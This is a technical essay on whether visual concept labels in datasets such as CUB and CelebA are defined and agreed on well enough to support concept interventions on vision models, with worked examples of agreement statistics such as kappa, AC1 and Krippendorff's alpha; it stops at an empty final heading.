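# Testing whether visual concept labels are defined well enough for interventions on vision models

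## What an intervention requires of a concept label

In computer vision, a concept is a visual property or part that people can name, such as a striped wing or a pointy nose. A concept label records someone's judgement that the concept is present in an image, absent from it, or present to some degree. Researchers use these labels to explain how a trained model sorts images into classes. They also use them for interventions, in which they deliberately change a concept's value to change the model's result. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) found that some researchers use "concept" to mean a high-level feature that matters to the model's decision, others anything that natural language can describe, and others a meaningful region of an image. None of these definitions requires that two people apply the same name to the same pictures.

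Correcting a model's score for a concept helps only if the person making the correction and the raters who labelled the training images use the concept's name for the same property, and the score tracks that property. Suppose a classifier that identifies birds from named concepts is given a photograph of a curlew, a wading bird with a long bill that bends downward. It gives "curved beak" a low score and outputs the wrong species. A person looks at the photograph and raises the score, using "curved" to mean that the whole bill bends. The raters may also have ticked "curved beak" for the hooked tip of a hawk's bill, and the model's score may respond mostly to length if most of the curved bills in training were also long. In either case, the person's observation is correct, but the classifier treats the raised score as evidence of a different property.

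### Correcting a score, shifting an internal state, editing a picture

The bird classifier above is a concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, build such a model from two functions. The function g takes an image x and returns a score for each concept. The function f takes those scores, and nothing else, and returns the class:

class = f(g(x))

To intervene on one concept, a person replaces its predicted score with the value they judge to be right, then reruns f with the other scores unchanged.

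The effect of an intervention depends on how the training examples were labelled. Suppose f computes a "curlew" total of 2 × (curved beak) + 1 × (long beak) − 2 and converts it to a probability with the logistic function. Predicted scores of 0.2 for curved and 0.9 for long give a total of −0.7 and a probability of 0.33. Setting "curved beak" to 1 raises the total to 0.9 and the probability to 0.71. The weight of 2 was learned from the training labels. If the raters had ticked "curved" for hawks and left it blank for curlews, training could well have produced a negative weight, and the same correct observation would have lowered the probability of "curlew".

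Koh and colleagues say that the validity of an intervention depends on how well the predicted concepts align with the true ones. Their experiment on knee X-rays supports this. The model predicts ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. Replacing two predicted concepts with their recorded values cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. In a control model trained with too little weight on concept accuracy, the same kind of correction slightly increased the error.

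They estimate alignment by concept accuracy, the model's accuracy at predicting the concept labels on held-out images. This check compares the scores with the labels, so a model that reproduces a muddled label perfectly passes. The intervention experiments have the same problem, because the "person" in them is a simulation that reads the correct value from the dataset and therefore always agrees with the labels. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, point out that work on these models often treats the human as an oracle who is always certain and always right.

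Many models have no concept scores to correct. For these, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, work with the activations, the numbers that a model computes at an intermediate layer. An analyst gathers a probe dataset: images that show the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random images without it. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them. If a stands for the activations of one image and h for the model's score for a class such as "zebra", the sensitivity of that class to the concept is

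S = lim (ε → 0) [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

S is the rate at which the zebra score changes for an infinitesimal shift towards "striped". An intervention usually means a finite step, from a to a + αv, and in a nonlinear model the slope at a does not determine how the score changes over that step.

Any two sets of images will yield some vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fit, typically 500 times with fresh random images, and discard concepts whose results are not consistent. This removes meaningless vectors, but a consistent vector can still represent something other than its name. When they fitted one to pictures of CEOs and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the three images closest to "CEO" were pinstripes. That is a useful discovery about the example images for someone explaining a model, but someone trying to add only "CEO" to an internal state may also add features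 of suit fabric. Koh and colleagues object more generally that even if a direction predicts a concept well, it does not show how to modify the activations so that only this concept changes.

The remaining option is to edit the picture. A researcher repaints the bill, or adjusts a generative model (a model that produces images) until it produces the same bird with a curved bill, then compares the classifier's outputs on both versions. This requires no access to the classifier's internals, but somebody has to decide which way the bill bends, how far, and what must stay the same. The label guides these decisions, either through the examples used to train the editing tool or through the raters who check the result.

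### Reliability, validity and the use of a label

Psychologists faced the same difficulty because they cannot observe anxiety or intelligence directly. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) gave the classic account of construct validity. The construct is the theoretical property, the test score is a measure of it, and the researcher must show that the score behaves as the theory of the construct predicts. Jacobs and Wallach (2021) brought this framework into the debate on fairness in computing. In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction between construct and measure to language models, and object to researchers simply renaming a convenient number "novelty" or "creativity". For concept labels, construct validity is how well the evidence supports reading a label as a measure of the concept it names, for a stated use.

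The best-known forms of evidence, convergent and discriminant validity, go back to Campbell and Fiske (1959). As *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes them, a new measure has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with established measures of the same or a similar concept, and discriminant validity if it correlates less strongly with measures of dissimilar concepts. Campbell and Fiske's design measures every concept with every method. For birds, a researcher could measure "curved beak" and "long beak" both by asking crowdworkers and by tracing the outline of the bill. The crowdworkers' "curved" labels should correlate with the traced curvature. If their "curved" and "long" labels correlate more strongly with each other than either does with the matching traced measurement, the labels probably reflect something about the questionnaire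 or the look of long bills in general. Length is then a nuisance attribute, a property distinct from the intended concept that may occur together with it.

Studies of language benchmarks have found failures of this sort. Desai and colleagues ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and found that a benchmark score meant to measure social bias ranked the models more like tests of reasoning than like other tests of bias. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (Porada, 2025) examined tests of whether a system can tell which expressions in a text refer to the same thing. The datasets define "the same thing" in competing ways, and they rank models differently. Neither result concerns images, but trusting the name of a visual concept would be the same mistake.

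Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent ratings of the same images agree. Raters who follow the instruction "tick *curved* for any bill that is not straight" might agree on every photograph, but their labels would still mislead someone who takes "curved" to mean a downward bend along the whole bill. High reliability therefore does not establish validity. Low reliability does limit validity, because if a second rater would often have given the opposite answer, a single rater's label cannot match the concept closely, whatever the concept is.

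Validity also depends on use. Messick, the psychologist whose account shaped modern educational testing, treated it as a judgement about the inferences and actions that people base on a score. Someone who searches a photo archive for "curved beak" gets the earlier mixture, with some hawks among the curlews, and scrolls past the hawks. The label is good enough for this search because it only has to bring enough good pictures near the top, and a person looks at each result before relying on it. An intervention uses the label directly in a calculation, so it needs a defensible value for each particular image, including those with borderline bills. It also requires knowing what would be different about the bird if that value changed, which search does not. Li and colleagues argue similarly that, in social science, no causal method can rigorously establish what a variable causes if the variable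 itself lacks validity.

### One named change, several possible effects

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, explain how this goes wrong even when every measurement is exact. Theories of causation usually assume that when an ideal intervention sets a variable to a value, the effects don't depend on how it was set. Their counterexample is total cholesterol, which is made up of HDL and LDL. In their hypothetical population, HDL tends to prevent heart disease and LDL tends to cause it.

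| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

A doctor can set a patient's total cholesterol to "medium" through two different combinations of HDL and LDL. One leaves the patient with a 0.1 probability of heart disease, the other with 0.8. With the frequencies that Spirtes and Scheines assume (20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently), the rate in the whole population is about 0.48, so the same named treatment can either help or harm. Among people who already have medium cholesterol the rate is about 0.61, which is the effect of neither combination. A randomised trial would produce a single figure that depended on how the drug happened to change HDL and LDL, and researchers could not detect this dependence from the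 data. An honest analyst would report the whole range, put explicit probabilities on the two combinations, or admit that the question has no determinate answer yet.

Whether an intervention is ambiguous also depends on the outcome. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends on the total alone, so "medium" gives 0.3 whichever of the two ways it arises. Setting total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease, but its effect on another disease in the model, which depends only on HDL, is still ambiguous.

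The attribute list of a widely used bird dataset, in the copy that jayelm (2019) posted on GitHub, includes the single label "bill shape curved up or down", with "hooked" as a separate entry. The label covers both an American avocet's bill, which curves up, and a long-billed curlew's, which curves down. In an invented example, a classifier gives "avocet" a probability of 0.3 for a wader with a straight bill. Editing the image to bend the bill upward raises the probability to 0.8, and bending it downward lowers it to 0.1. Both edits change "curved up or down" from absent to present. A researcher whose editing tool always bends bills upward would report that a curved bill makes the classifier favour "avocet", but that result would depend on the tool as much as on the classifier.

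The ambiguity is harder to see in a concept bottleneck model, because setting one score to 1 looks precise. But upward and downward bills share that score, and its weight reflects the mixture of the two in the training photographs, much as the figure of 0.61 reflects a mixture of patients. The direction may not matter if the task is only to separate waders from finches, but a label that leaves it out is useless for telling an avocet from a curlew.

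### Two datasets: CUB and CelebA

The dataset with that label is CUB, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* (Wah, Branson and colleagues, 2011). It contains 11,788 Flickr photographs of 200 bird species. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk labelled the photographs with 312 yes/no attributes in 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. The vocabulary came from an online tool for identifying birds. Wah and colleagues warned that attribute labels are more prone to error and subjectivity than species labels.

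Five workers marked the position of each body part in every image, and the dataset uses the median. But according to Koh and colleagues, each attribute label came from a single crowdworker who was not a birding expert, and one worker might call a belly red where another would call it rufous, a reddish brown. Because each label records only one person's opinion, the attribute file can't be used to compute how often two people would agree about the same photograph.

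The file records whether workers were guessing, probably right or definitely right. Collins and colleagues describe these certainty marks as highly coarse. The marks also don't measure agreement, since a worker can be sure that a bill is "curved" in a sense that nobody else uses.

Most intervention results on CUB do not use these labels directly. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, gave every bird of the species the winning value, and kept the 112 attributes that were then present in at least ten species. The resulting labels are class-level, so when their simulated expert "corrects" a wing colour, the new value describes the species and may not match the bird in the photograph. Koh and colleagues call their CUB results optimistic for this reason, and because the simulated expert makes no mistakes.

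CelebA, the standard dataset for faces, has 202,599 images of celebrities and 40 yes/no attributes, such as "pointy nose". Its creators published almost nothing about how the images were labelled. Outsiders therefore cannot check what the labellers understood by "pointy nose", and would have to show the faces to new raters to find out whether people agree on it.

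## Writing the definition and setting up the rating task

CelebA's labels came without definitions, so anyone repeating the labelling must first define "pointy nose" and the other 39 attributes. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) defines one attribute, "mouth slightly open", and then relabels the whole dataset for that attribute.

Two annotators who independently labelled whether the mouth was open in 1,000 random faces disagreed on only 17. But some photographs show a person with a straw, a cigarette or a glass between lips that otherwise touch, and the attribute's name alone doesn't make clear whether that mouth is open. Wu and colleagues counted it as open. Their test is essentially whether the lips touch, but in some photographs nobody can tell.

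They could reasonably have ruled the other way. If a classifier is meant to detect who is speaking, a smoker's closed lips should count as "no". Counting them as "yes" teaches the model to treat cigarettes as evidence of an open mouth, so raising the score later would also add some cigarette features. The ruling therefore depends on the planned intervention, and the researcher should ask what they would want switching the concept on to change in each doubtful picture.

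A definition for the curlew's bill might read "in side view, the whole bill bends downward". A slight bend counts if it runs the full length. A hawk's hooked tip and an avocet's upward bend don't count. Raters give a separate answer when the bill points at the camera.

Researchers are unlikely to think of all such cases themselves. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, studied 20 definitions by professional content moderators and interviewed five moderators. Moderators typically list kinds of image that are in or out of scope, then search for borderline pictures. For "beautiful images", a definition that included city parks and excluded factories didn't settle whether to include an industrial site that had become a park. When people without moderation experience had to find borderline images themselves, they tried 7.3 searches on average and often kept returning to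 one kind of ambiguity. Looking through the dataset is safer, especially since many of the moderators' hard cases were cropped, blurred or partly covered.

The instructions should show some of these pictures. In *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) gave 864 annotators one of three sets of instructions for outlining surgical instruments. Longer text, with counterexamples and rare cases, was no better than short text, but adding pictures to the longer text cut severe errors by a median of 34% across five labelling providers. The version with pictures also had more words (961 against 446, as counted in *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2024). The pictures are still the likelier cause, because the earlier increase from 168 to 446 words had not helped. The 2024 study also found that better instructions helped more than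 the labelling companies' internal checks. The benefit may be larger or smaller when people judge a bill's shape instead of outlining an instrument.

### What raters should see

Raters should normally see the same crop as the model. Wu and colleagues showed their annotators cropped faces and judged 55.8% of CelebA's "wearing necklace" labels wrong. They suspect that the original labellers saw the full photographs, including necklaces that the crops cut off. A model trained on the crops would have to predict these necklaces from hair or make-up, and a correction to "necklace" would then act partly on those predictions.

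Resolution matters for the same reason. The classifiers in this study receive images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a rater who zooms in on a larger original may see a gap between the lips that isn't visible in the version the classifiers receive.

Raters can also mark features they expect but don't see. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of how well models read visible evidence, tells its annotators to leave out inferred past states, future events and general expectations about a scene. For birds, this would mean not ticking "long tail" just because the species has one.

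### Absent, hidden or borderline

A microphone in front of the mouth differs from a cigarette because it hides the lips, so no definition of "open" can settle the label. Wu and colleagues added a third answer, "information not visible", which 797 images received. They dropped another 166 images as unusable. The count of hidden mouths may be too low, since nobody inspected a large part of the dataset by eye.

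On a yes/no form, a rater may answer "no" because the mouth is closed, because something hides it, or because the lips are parted so slightly that the answer is unclear. Only closed mouths should be labelled "no", and a correction to "no" has its intended meaning only if the training images with that label show closed mouths.

Suppose a classifier identifies singers, and 200 of its training photographs are labeled "no" for "mouth slightly open". In 160 of them the lips are visibly closed, and 8 of those people are singers. In the other 40 a microphone hides the mouth, and 36 of those people are singers. The model learns a 22% chance of a singer (44 out of 200) from "no" alone. It is then given a photograph of a politician with closed lips and wrongly scores the mouth as open. A person corrects the score to "no", which sets the chance of a singer to 22%, although it should be 5% because the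 lips are visibly closed.

How raters label borderline cases affects where the concept begins. If they tick "no" whenever the lips are barely apart, the model learns that "open" starts at a wider gap. A researcher might then edit a face to part the lips slightly, see no change in the score, and conclude that the model doesn't use the mouth.

The form should have separate answers for "can't see" and "borderline" because the two problems need different fixes. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the instructions lack the information to settle the answer, from impossibility, where the data lack it. It recommends including an answer option for items that raters cannot label. Borderline mouths may require a clearer rule or a graded scale. If the mouth is hidden, the researcher can get another photograph or leave that image out when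 training this concept.

Researchers can collect "can't tell" answers and still lose the information in them. *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) offers that answer to five raters per item, but discards those votes and trains on the rest. If two raters can't tell and three agree, the remaining votes make the raters look unanimous.

Class-level labels can cause the opposite error by marking a property "yes" when it is hidden in the photograph. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compares labels for individual bird photographs with species-wide labels and finds much lower agreement on tails and fine details of shape than on overall colour and size. When the species label is "yes" and the photograph's label is "no", the property is typically hidden by the bird's pose, the camera angle or an obstruction.

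### Relabelling "mouth slightly open"

Wu and colleagues first checked samples of the old labels and judged 20.9% of the "false" labels wrong, compared with 1.6% of the "true" ones. They then labelled the whole test set by hand and trained several classifiers on random parts of it. These classifiers labelled the remaining images, which the researchers grouped by how much the classifiers agreed. Where agreement was high, people checked a sample and accepted the group if its estimated error was below 5%. They labelled small groups with low agreement by hand and sent large groups that failed the check into another round. In total, people labelled 60,858 images, 30% of the dataset.

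The share of mouths labelled open rose from 48.3% to 63.4%, so at least 29,990 of the 104,657 "false" labels (29%) must have changed to "true". This is well above the 20.9% from the initial check. The relabelling may have used a broader definition than the check did, or the classifiers may have made errors on images that nobody inspected.

Wu and colleagues then trained four kinds of neural network on each set of labels. The table gives the range of their accuracies when training and validation used the same set of labels.

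| Training labels | Accuracy on original test labels | Accuracy on cleaned test labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.95–94.16% | 85.17–85.98% |
| Cleaned | 85.27–86.13% | 95.15–95.49% |

They measured 95.49% and 94.16% against different test labels, yet present the first as an improvement on the second. Within either column, the networks do about eight to ten points better when their training labels match the test labels. The accuracies therefore show that networks learn noticeably different concepts from the old and new labels, but not which labels fit the phrase better. Support for the new labels comes from the explicit definition and from maps of the image regions that influenced one of the networks. These regions centred on the mouth with the cleaned labels but had no clear focus with the original ones.

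For an intervention, the mismatch between definition and label matters more than the extra point of accuracy. According to the initial check, a person following the new definition would reject about one in five of the original "false" labels, so they would often correct a network that had accurately reproduced its training labels.

### Choosing the form of the answer

| Question to the rater | What the answer gives | What it leaves open |
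|---|---|---|
| Are the lips apart? | A yes or no that fits directly into a concept score | How far apart they are |
| How far apart are they, from 0 to 4? | A degree | Whether one rater's 2 is another's 3 |
| In which of two pictures are they farther apart? | An order | Where "open" begins |
| How probable is it that they are apart? | The rater's doubt | Whether 0.5 reflects a poor view or a borderline mouth |

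Comparisons suit properties that come in degrees. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a person who smiles a little. Raters may struggle to label that face as smiling or not smiling, but they can say that it smiles more than one face and less than another. The survey reports that such answers are more reliable, though raters still disagree about them. Comparisons are also expensive to collect, since 1,000 images form 499,500 pairs, and a study can show only some of them. An ordering also has no zero point, so someone correcting a score can't use it to determine what value to enter.

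A rating scale can mix up how well an image fits a definition with how easy the fit is to see. Wang and colleagues use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, to rate from 1 to 5 how well an image fits a definition. A 4 can reflect slight ambiguity in the definition or slight visual complexity in the image, and a 3 means weak evidence. They then divide the ratings into "in" and "out" at 3, after which the reason for a rating can't be recovered.

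Stated probabilities have a similar weakness, since one person's 0.7 may be another's 0.9. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected labels, confidence scores and explanations from people who judged the same statement against a text and against an image, and warns that annotators may use confidence scores in systematically different ways. If the intervention switches a concept on or off, a yes/no question with separate "borderline" and "can't see" answers is the simplest adequate form. If it changes the concept's degree, raters need a scale with an example picture at each point.

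### Raters and images

The raters should include the kind of people who will later make the corrections. If ornithologists will correct "curved beak", labels from crowdworkers alone won't show whether the two groups mean the same thing by it. Professional annotators may make fewer errors than crowdworkers and still not share an ornithologist's idea of "curved". In the 2022 experiment by Rädsch and colleagues, the odds of a severe error for professional annotators were 0.09 times those for crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk.

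The number of raters each image needs depends on how the answers will be used. If 80% of suitable raters would call a mouth open, a single rater will say so 80% of the time and a majority of five will say so 94% of the time. If opinion is evenly split, even a majority of 25 is equally likely to go either way, but the 25 answers estimate the split with a standard error of 0.10, compared with 0.22 for five answers.

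Adding raters only where they disagree saves money, but it makes raters look more unanimous than they are. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (2025) starts with three raters per image and adds more, up to nine, while agreement is below 0.7. 9,496 images never reached that level. When opinion on a yes/no question is evenly split, the first three raters all agree by chance a quarter of the time, and no more are added.

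Results from a random sample of images apply to the whole dataset, but the sample contains few examples of a rare concept. Wu and colleagues therefore checked at least 500 images for each original label value. They judged 43.4% of 500 "bald" labels wrong and 0.4% of 972 "not bald" labels wrong. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 15%, but in a dataset where 3% of faces are labeled "bald", the rate would be about 1.7%. Anyone who oversamples a concept therefore has to reweight the results by the label's prevalence.

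*Seeing is not Enough* samples its images near the boundaries between categories. This exposes gaps in a definition quickly, but it makes raters look worse than they would on random images. A study can use both random and borderline images, as long as it reports the results for each separately.

### Repeated images and a pilot round

Each rater should see some images twice, with a gap in between and without being told. Suppose two raters disagree on 20 of 100 images. Inconsistency alone could explain this if each rater also changes their own answer on about 20% of the repeated images, but if both repeat nearly all their own answers, they are probably applying different rules.

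The first effect was large in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026). The reference annotator, whose labels were the standard for everyone else, relabelled 232 frames after three months and changed 54% of the exact labels. Most changes were small. Of the 161 frames that got a visibility class both times, 94% moved by at most one class. Such checks are rare in language research. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 among more than 80,000 papers. Researchers have not agreed on how long to wait between the two ratings.

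A pilot round comes before the rating task because definitions change once people start to use them. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of ambiguous video labelling, updated its annotation guide after each batch of annotators. Later batches therefore used a different guide, so differences between batches could come from the wording as well as the people. Revising the guide on pilot images and then freezing it avoids this problem.

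A pilot can also test a single sentence in the instructions. *CounterCount* (2026) compares two groups of annotators who count things in pictures, some of which have been digitally altered. One group also reads a warning that ends "Count only what you actually see." Apart from the warning, both groups have the same qualification test and interface, and 25 people per group answer for each image. A researcher could test the cigarette rule in the same way.

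The frozen text may not reach the raters intact. In interviews for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025), one practitioner described instructions that were incomplete or altered by the time annotators got them. Outsiders often can't check what instructions raters received. The 2022 study by Rädsch and colleagues found that 76% of recent competitions at a leading medical imaging society reported no labelling instructions.

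### Same sentence, different readings

A careful definition reduces disagreement, but raters may still read it differently. The raters in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* had written rules that separated "substantial cloud overlap" from "mostly or completely hidden", but each rater had to decide what amounts "substantial" and "mostly" meant. On frames that the reference annotator had called cloudy, 59% of votes were for "obscured" and only 21% for "cloudy". This confusion appeared in every session and for every rater with more than thirty votes on the reference frames. The reference annotator often changed their own labels, so the "obscured" votes can't all be counted as mistakes by the raters.

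More precise wording can move the dispute to another word. Kovashka and colleagues describe two people who judged whether very similar boots were "ornate". One said a boot with a flower print was ornate, because the print was unusual on a rubber boot and stood out against the black. The other said a boot with a camouflage print was not, because ornate means decorated with extra items and the print was part of the boot. If a researcher adopted the second person's explanation as the definition, the first person could accept it and still count the flowers as extra.

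## Measuring agreement between raters

The two people who disagreed about the boots might agree on almost every other pair. A researcher can measure how far people share a concept by asking at least two raters to judge the same images independently and counting how often their answers match. There are several ways to summarize those counts as a single number, and two of them can give results as different as 0.42 and 0.95 for the same answers.

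Percentage agreement is the share of images on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters judge 1,000 bird photographs for two concepts and disagree on 50 photographs for each concept.

| | "Hooked beak" | "Striped wing" |
|---|---|---|
| Both say present | 20 | 475 |
| Only rater A says present | 25 | 25 |
| Only rater B says present | 25 | 25 |
| Both say absent | 930 | 475 |

The raters agree on 95% of the photographs for both "hooked beak" and "striped wing". But each rater ticks "hooked beak" on 45 photographs, and both tick it on only 20. The percentage is still high because it includes the 930 birds that plainly lack a hooked beak, which don't show that the raters share an idea of what one looks like. Agreement on positives leaves these out. It is twice the number of photographs that both raters call present, divided by the total number of "present" answers. That gives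 40/90, or 0.44, for "hooked beak" and 950/1,000, or 0.95, for "striped wing".

### Allowing for chance

Raters who tick pictures at random still agree on some of them, and on most of them if both tick very few. Cohen's kappa and its relatives subtract this expected agreement:

coefficient = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 if the raters always agree, 0 if they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often.

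The coefficients differ in how they estimate p_e. Cohen's kappa uses each rater's own rate of "present" answers, p₁ and p₂. Scott's pi uses the average of the two rates, p. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the formulas:

Cohen: p_e = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Scott: p_e = p² + (1 − p)²

In the example, both raters tick equally often, so the two coefficients are the same. For "hooked beak", p_e is 0.045² + 0.955² = 0.914, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.914) / (1 − 0.914) = 0.42. For "striped wing", p_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.90.

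Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one rater is more lenient than the other. Suppose a lenient rater calls the cheekbones high in 756 of 1,000 faces, and a strict rater calls them high in only 244 of those 756, so they disagree on 512 faces. Cohen's kappa is 0.19 because it uses each rater's own rate to estimate chance agreement, and raters with such different rates would agree less often by chance. Scott's pi is −0.02 because it uses the same average rate for both raters, so the difference in their habits counts as disagreement. Scott's pi is usually the better choice for concept labels, because a training set mixes the answers of many raters without marking which came from lenient ones.

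### The dispute over rare concepts

Statisticians call the drop from 0.90 to 0.42 the kappa paradox. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* calls it highly contradictory that kappa can be low for a rare disease when raters almost always agree.

According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the statistician Kilem Gwet attributes the problem to how kappa calculates chance agreement. His alternative, AC1, uses p_e = 2p(1 − p) for a yes/no question, which can't exceed 0.5. It assumes that raters guess on only some images and agree by luck on half of those. The estimated share of guesses is 4p(1 − p), or 17% for "hooked beak", which gives a p_e of 0.086 and an AC1 of 0.95. For "striped wing", AC1 is 0.90, the same as kappa.

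Gwet's complaint has some merit. Suppose each rater independently mislabels 2.6% of photographs, whatever the bird looks like. If 2% of the birds actually have hooked beaks and half have striped wings, these errors produce almost exactly the counts in the table. The raters would then be equally accurate on both concepts, but the kappa for hooked beaks would be less than half the kappa for striped wings.

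Under the same assumptions, however, only 43% of the "hooked beak" ticks are right, compared with 97% of the "striped wing" ticks. A model trained on one rater's labels would therefore be trained on more false hooked beaks than real ones. Kappa reflects this difference between the labels, but AC1 obscures it. AC1 can also be high when raters tick at random. If two people each tick 45 of the 1,000 photographs at random, they will agree on about 914, giving a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.91.

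The estimate of guessing is the weak point because it depends only on how common the concept is. For "striped wing", the formula treats every answer as a guess, no matter how carefully the raters looked. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) tested both coefficients on diagnoses of personality disorder. Gwet co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

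Some researchers report both coefficients, as *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* does for marks in shed milk teeth. It's better to publish the four counts as well, since readers can compute any of these figures from them. For an intervention on a rare concept, agreement on positives is the most useful figure. Suppose rater A later corrects a model trained on rater B's labels. B recorded no hooked beak in 25 of the 45 photographs where A would enter "hooked beak".

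### More raters, missing ratings and scales

Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more raters. Every image needs the same number of ratings, but different people can rate different images. The observed agreement for an image is the share of rater pairs that gave the same label. If four out of five raters say "present", six of the ten pairs match, so the agreement is 0.6. The researcher averages this over the images and estimates chance agreement from the overall shares of "present" and "absent".

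Crowdsourced studies often end up with gaps because people leave partway through. Krippendorff's alpha allows for these. It compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement D_e that would be expected if someone shuffled all the answers and dealt them out to the images at random:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

In this small example, a dash marks a missing rating.

| Image | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
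|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | present | present | present |
| 2 | present | absent | – |
| 3 | absent | absent | absent |
| 4 | absent | – | – |
| 5 | absent | absent | present |

Image 4 drops out because it has only one answer, so there is no pair to compare. That leaves 11 answers, five "present" and six "absent". Each image is weighted by its number of answers. The only pair of answers for image 2 disagrees, which contributes 2 × 1 = 2. Two of the three pairs for image 5 disagree, which contributes 3 × 2/3 = 2. D_o is therefore 4/11, or about 0.364. Two answers drawn at random from the 11 would differ with probability 2 × 5 × 6 / (11 × 10), or about 0.545. Alpha is 1 − 0.364/0.545, or about 0.33.

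With two raters, yes/no answers and no missing ratings, alpha equals Scott's pi plus a small correction that shrinks as the number of images grows.

Alpha is misleading if raters skip the images they find hard, because the remaining answers are for easier images. Coding "can't see" as missing data also hides disagreement, as does discarding "can't tell" votes. To find out how much the raters disagree about visibility, a researcher can calculate alpha twice, once with "can't see" as a third answer and once with it as missing data.

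*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) points out that alpha also works for ratings of degree. If raters score how far apart the lips are from 0 to 4, the researcher can weight each disagreement by the squared difference, so that a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts sixteen times as much as one between 0 and 1.

The intraclass correlation is the usual choice for complete ratings on a numerical scale. It splits the variation in the scores into differences between images, consistent differences between raters, and the rest:

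ICC = V_images / (V_images + V_raters + V_rest)

Suppose one rater scores four mouths 0, 1, 2 and 3 and another scores the same mouths 1, 2, 3 and 4. V_images is 1.67, V_raters is 0.5 and V_rest is 0, so the ICC is 0.77. A second version of the ICC leaves out V_raters and gives a perfect 1, because the second rater's scores are all one point higher. For an intervention, the researcher needs the first version, because the person making the correction has to enter a particular number. In a scale version of the prevalence problem, both ICCs tend to fall when the images resemble each other, because V_images shrinks.

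| Design | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Two interchangeable raters, yes/no answers for every image | Scott's pi |
| Two particular raters whose different habits don't matter | Cohen's kappa |
| The same number of ratings per image, from a changing group | Fleiss's kappa |
| Missing ratings, or different numbers of ratings per image | Krippendorff's alpha |
| A rare concept | Agreement on positives and the raw counts, beside any coefficient |
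| A numerical scale without gaps | Intraclass correlation that includes V_raters |

According to *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016), Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha adapt most easily of these measures to different numbers of raters and answer categories.

### Cut-offs and intervals

Many papers interpret coefficients with Landis and Koch's bands, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary. For Krippendorff's alpha, *Assessing Data Quality of Annotations with Krippendorff Alpha* (2019) gives 0.67 as the benchmark for good agreement and 0.8 for very good.

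With these bands, agreement on "hooked beak" is moderate by kappa and almost perfect by AC1. The random tickers' AC1 of 0.91 also counts as almost perfect. The radiology review warns against using the bands for AC1, but *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy* counts 0.80 or more as excellent for both coefficients. A fixed kappa cut-off also requires different percentages of agreement for different concepts, depending on how often raters answer "present". A kappa of 0.8 requires 90% agreement if half the answers are "present", but 98.3% if only 4.5% are. None of the cut-offs accounts for how a wrong label would affect the intervention.

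Any coefficient also depends on which images the raters judged. To estimate the resulting uncertainty by bootstrapping, a researcher draws 1,000 images at random from the 1,000 in the study, putting each one back after drawing it, so some images appear more than once and others not at all. Each image keeps all its ratings. The researcher computes the coefficient for the new set, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

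For the two bird concepts, a standard large-sample formula gives intervals of about 0.29 to 0.55 for "hooked beak" and 0.87 to 0.93 for "striped wing", and a bootstrap should give similar ones. The first interval is much wider because it depends on only 70 photographs that at least one rater ticked. If a dataset contains several photographs of the same person, the researcher should resample people instead of photographs. These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of images. With only two raters, resampling cannot show how another pair would have answered.

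### Three checks on CelebA

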